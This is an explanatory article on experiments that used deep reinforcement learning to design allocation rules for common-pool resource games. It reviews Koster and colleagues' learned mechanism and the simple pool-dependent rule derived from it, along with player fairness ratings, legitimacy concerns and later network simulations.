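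If the mechanism hands out the whole pool each time, the pool stays the same size when players return 1/1.4, or 5/7, of what they get. Starting from a full pool of 200 units, they can keep about 57 units between them each round, or nearly 2,300 over the game. If they return only half, they keep 100 units in the first round, but the pool shrinks to 140, then to 98, and the total they keep never passes 334.

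The players did not know how many rounds there would be. Their pay depended on their surplus up to a randomly chosen round, so money they kept late in the game was less likely to count. This gave them less reason to empty the pool near the end.

### Free riding and poverty traps

Under equal allocation, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 units to the pool but gets only 0.35 units back in the next round. A player therefore gains more in the short run by keeping the unit, and can free ride on what the others return.

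Proportional allocation divides the pool according to what each player returned in the previous round. As long as the pool is below its limit, a returned unit comes back to the same player as 1.4 units, so players no longer gain by free riding. But a player who returns nothing gets no offer in the next round, so they have nothing to return and never get another offer. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap. An offer of less than one unit has the same effect, because players can return only whole units.

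*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, illustrates both problems with a sample round. Four players receive 50 units each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned units grow to 58.8. Under equal allocation, each player then gets 14.7 units, including the two who kept everything. Under proportional allocation, the two who contributed get 19.6 and 39.2, and the other two get nothing for the rest of the game.

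### Training for surplus

As in Democratic AI, the team built virtual players from recordings of people. The recordings covered 537 games, 234 of which used a prototype network as the allocator. Before each decision, a virtual player receives the four current offers, everyone's previous returns and the size of the pool, and predicts what fraction of their own offer a person would return.

The mechanism is a graph neural network, which represents the players as connected points and applies the same calculation to each. It outputs five shares, one for each player and one to leave in the pool. A player's place in the list cannot affect their offer, and the four offers in the first round are equal. The team rewarded the network only for the players' total surplus over 40 rounds, not for equality.

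The network's memory of earlier rounds seems to have made little difference, because a version the team trained without it was only slightly less effective.

### The first test with people

In Experiment 1, 160 new groups of four played under the learned mechanism or one of three baselines, with 40 groups in each condition. The baselines made equal offers in the first round and then followed one formula:

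offer to player *i* = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (player *i*'s share of the last round's returns)

Allocation is equal when *w* is 1, proportional when *w* is 0, and mixed when *w* is 0.5. The table shows how unequal the players' surpluses were and how often the pool lasted for all 40 rounds. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one player has everything.

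| Mechanism | Gini coefficient | Pool lasted | Pool lasted with all four players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | just over 0.2 | 65% | probably 55% |

The learned mechanism produced about 150% more surplus than proportional allocation, the best baseline on that measure. The equal and mixed rules had lower Gini coefficients, but mainly because their pools tended to collapse and leave everyone with little.

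The last figure in the table is uncertain because Koster and colleagues write that 65% of games lasted and "55% of these were with all four players". Literally, "these" are the 26 surviving games (65% of 40), but 55% of 26 is not a whole number, while 55% of all 40 games is exactly 22. On the literal reading, about 14 games would still have kept all four players, compared with 12 under the mixed rule.

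The learned mechanism's advantage over proportional allocation was that it kept more people in the game, though it did not keep the pool going significantly longer. Under proportional allocation, several players typically dropped out early and left one person to maintain the pool. In the preprint's simulations, virtual players left alone this way returned more than the pool needed, which may help explain why proportional allocation produced a lower surplus.

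The virtual players closely predicted the results with real people, including how surplus and inequality varied from game to game. The team also used them to simulate 512 games of up to 1,000 rounds. The pool lasted 271 rounds on average under the learned mechanism, 105 under proportional allocation and 32 under equal allocation. That average means at most 27% of games under the learned mechanism can have reached the 1,000-round limit, so in most games it only delayed the collapse.

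### Strict when the pool is low

The learned mechanism shares the pool fairly equally when it is full, but when it is low, the mechanism favours the players who return the most. To check that the size of the pool was driving this, Koster and colleagues gave the network false pool sizes. When they understated the pool by 90%, the network behaved much like the proportional rule. When they overstated it, the offers became more equal.

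The network often cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only about one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Koster and colleagues compare this to forgiving versions of tit-for-tat, which punish a defection but soon go back to cooperating.

They also found that the size of an offer was more closely related to what the player returned in the same round than to what that player had returned before. They take this as a sign that the network's larger initial offers lead players to return more. That may be right, but players can return only what they have received, so larger offers would tend to go with larger returns even if they did not make players more willing to give back.

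The preprint's supplement shows that the network sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizable amount. These exclusions are harder to justify, and the players would have had good reason to think the mechanism unfair.

### A rule that fits in one line

The network's policy was hard to explain to players, so the team wrote a simple rule that imitates its main feature. It uses the same formula as the baselines, but *w* now depends on how full the pool is:

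*w* = (*R* / 200)²²

The team tried many exponents on the virtual players, and 22 produced the most surplus. With such a high exponent, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows what the rule offers a player who returned nothing in the previous round.

| Pool | *w* | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.00 | 50 units |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 units |
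| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 units |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 units |
| 160 | 0.01 | 0.3 units |

In the simulations, sharing more equally at lower levels worked badly because players came back with too little to take a real part in the game.

Suppose the pool has fallen to 100 units and two free riders are excluded. If the other two players return 90% of what they get, the pool grows to 126, then 159, then 200, and after three rounds everyone gets 50 units again. If they return only 5/7, the pool stays at 100 and the free riders stay excluded. The free riders can therefore come back only if the other two keep less than they could without shrinking the pool.

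The rule also lets free riders back in unconditionally. A player could keep all 50 units whenever the pool is full, sit out until it refills and then repeat this. If that took three rounds, the player would earn 50 units, compared with about 43 from a steady, sustainable share over the same period. People played only one game under this rule in the experiments, so they had little time to discover this strategy.

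### More surplus, less approval

Experiment 2 compared the simple rule, the learned mechanism and proportional allocation, again with 40 groups each. The simple rule and the learned mechanism both produced more surplus than proportional allocation, with no significant difference between the two. The simple rule led to more equal outcomes than either of the others.

The team then retrained the virtual players and the network on 990 games, including games played under the first learned mechanism and the simple rule. In Experiment 3, with 80 groups per mechanism, the retrained network produced more surplus than the simple rule (p < 0.05) but also more inequality (p < 0.001). In further simulations, the team added a penalty for inequality to the network's objective. Raising the penalty reduced both inequality and surplus.

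After Experiments 2 and 3, players rated the mechanism they had just played under on a five-point scale. Although the retrained network had produced more surplus, they clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

However, the instructions favoured the simple rule. Players under the simple rule read that the "manager" would give flowers (the game's name for units) to everyone when there were plenty, and mainly to those who had returned the most when there were few. Players under the network read only that the manager aimed for everyone to make as much money as possible, which probably helps explain why they found its policy harder to understand. People may also judge an unexplained exclusion unfair even when it serves the group.

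We therefore can't tell from the ratings how much of the preference came from the rule itself and how much from the explanation. The simple rule's greater equality may also have contributed to the preference. A fairer test would explain both mechanisms in similar detail, or neither, and let each player try both before choosing, as Democratic AI did.

Experiment 4 tested whether the network's advantage would last as players gained experience. Forty groups played three games in a row under the retrained network, and another 40 did so under proportional allocation. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Players were paid for the whole game. The network produced more surplus than proportional allocation in all three games. Its surplus grew from the first game to the third, while surplus under proportional allocation fell.

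The proportional groups did worse even though their instructions said the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. But the instructions also said that a player who took more might earn more than the others, which may have tempted some players to do so. The team did not test the simple rule in this experiment, so it remains unclear whether experienced players would learn to exploit it.

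### Opaque rules and public legitimacy

Tacchetti and colleagues argue that social policies gain legitimacy by being transparent, and that the outputs of deep networks are often hard to interpret. They suggest there may be a fundamental trade-off between power and transparency in such systems. Democratic AI had dealt with this by using a network without memory. The 2025 team instead trained a more complex network, studied its behaviour and wrote a rule that people could read.

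The network's main contribution was the idea that the degree of equality should depend on how much there is to share. With that idea, the team needed only the virtual players and a search over one number to produce the rule. Koster and colleagues present this as a way for machine learning to help by "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers".

But the simple rule cannot explain the network's own decisions. For example, a player whom the network cut off after a sizable return could not learn why from the rule. If a government used the network itself, people would still be subject to a policy that nobody could fully explain.

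Tacchetti and colleagues also discuss the fear of "algocracy", in which machines decide society's rules instead of voters. They describe the research as largely proof-of-concept and say its mechanisms are not ready for real use, especially in sensitive areas such as wealth redistribution and public health. Koster's team suggest looking for applications where data already exist and experiments are safe, such as managing queues in an amusement park or rewarding contributions to a virtual community.

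### Quotas without self-government

All the participants were recruited online from the UK and the US, and the team collected no demographic data, so they could not check whether the mechanism works better for some groups than for others. They also discarded every game in which someone dropped out, about 10% of them. This could make a mechanism look better than it was if it drove dissatisfied people away, though the loss was much smaller than in The Good Shepherd's human test.

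The mechanism has more power than most managers of a real resource. In a fishery, people choose how much to take, and someone has to detect and stop those who take too much. In this game, players receive a preset offer and cannot take more, so the offer works like a quota that nobody can break, and excluding someone needs no enforcement.

The players also could not talk, make agreements or punish each other. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how groups use such means to manage shared resources themselves. Her *Beyond Markets and States*, a revised version of her 2009 Nobel lecture, reports that isolated, anonymous people in laboratory experiments take too much from a common pool, and that letting them talk reduces the overuse and raises their joint earnings. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work adds that many people will pay to punish free riders. Ostrom also cited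 large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world, which challenge the assumption that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

Koster's team deliberately studied groups that could not organise themselves, and their results apply to such groups. In every condition, an allocator divided the resource among players who could not communicate. The experiments therefore cannot rule out that groups able to talk would have done as well under equal allocation as the silent groups did under the network.

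### From one pool to a network

Many real resources consist of overlapping local pools. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulated 50 players in a network. Each player is at the centre of a pool that they share with their direct neighbours. Players build up savings, pay running costs and cannot contribute if their savings fall below a minimum. They tend to copy neighbours who earn more.

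Equal allocation again led to collapse. Under proportional allocation, only about half the players cooperated, and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65. A trained allocator raised cooperation to nearly 100% and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3 in 200-step tests on networks where a few players have many connections.

Koster's simple rule helped to train this new network. Early in training, the network imitated three "teachers": equal allocation, proportional allocation and the simple rule. Seven of eight training runs succeeded with all three teachers, and none of eight succeeded without the simple rule.

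The new network's policy differed from its teacher's. Oin and colleagues approximated its behaviour with a mixture of simple rules, as Koster's team had done. In networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, equal sharing had a weight of 40% in the mixture where players' average savings were lowest, and 4% at the next level up. Koster's rule, by contrast, shares least equally when resources are scarce. However, the new policy responds to savings while Koster's responds to the size of the pool, and the approximation was least accurate where savings were lowest. Still, the difference makes sense, since being strict with players who are too poor to contribute could keep them out for good. Being strict in hard times may suit Koster's game better than it suits shared resources in general.

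Oin's team also wrote a rule that accounts for how many neighbours a player has. In runs of 20,000 steps on unfamiliar networks, it performed better than the trained allocator, whose results deteriorated on some types of network. All of these tests used only simulated players that followed a fixed copying rule, so the players could not object if an allocator treated their better-connected neighbours differently.
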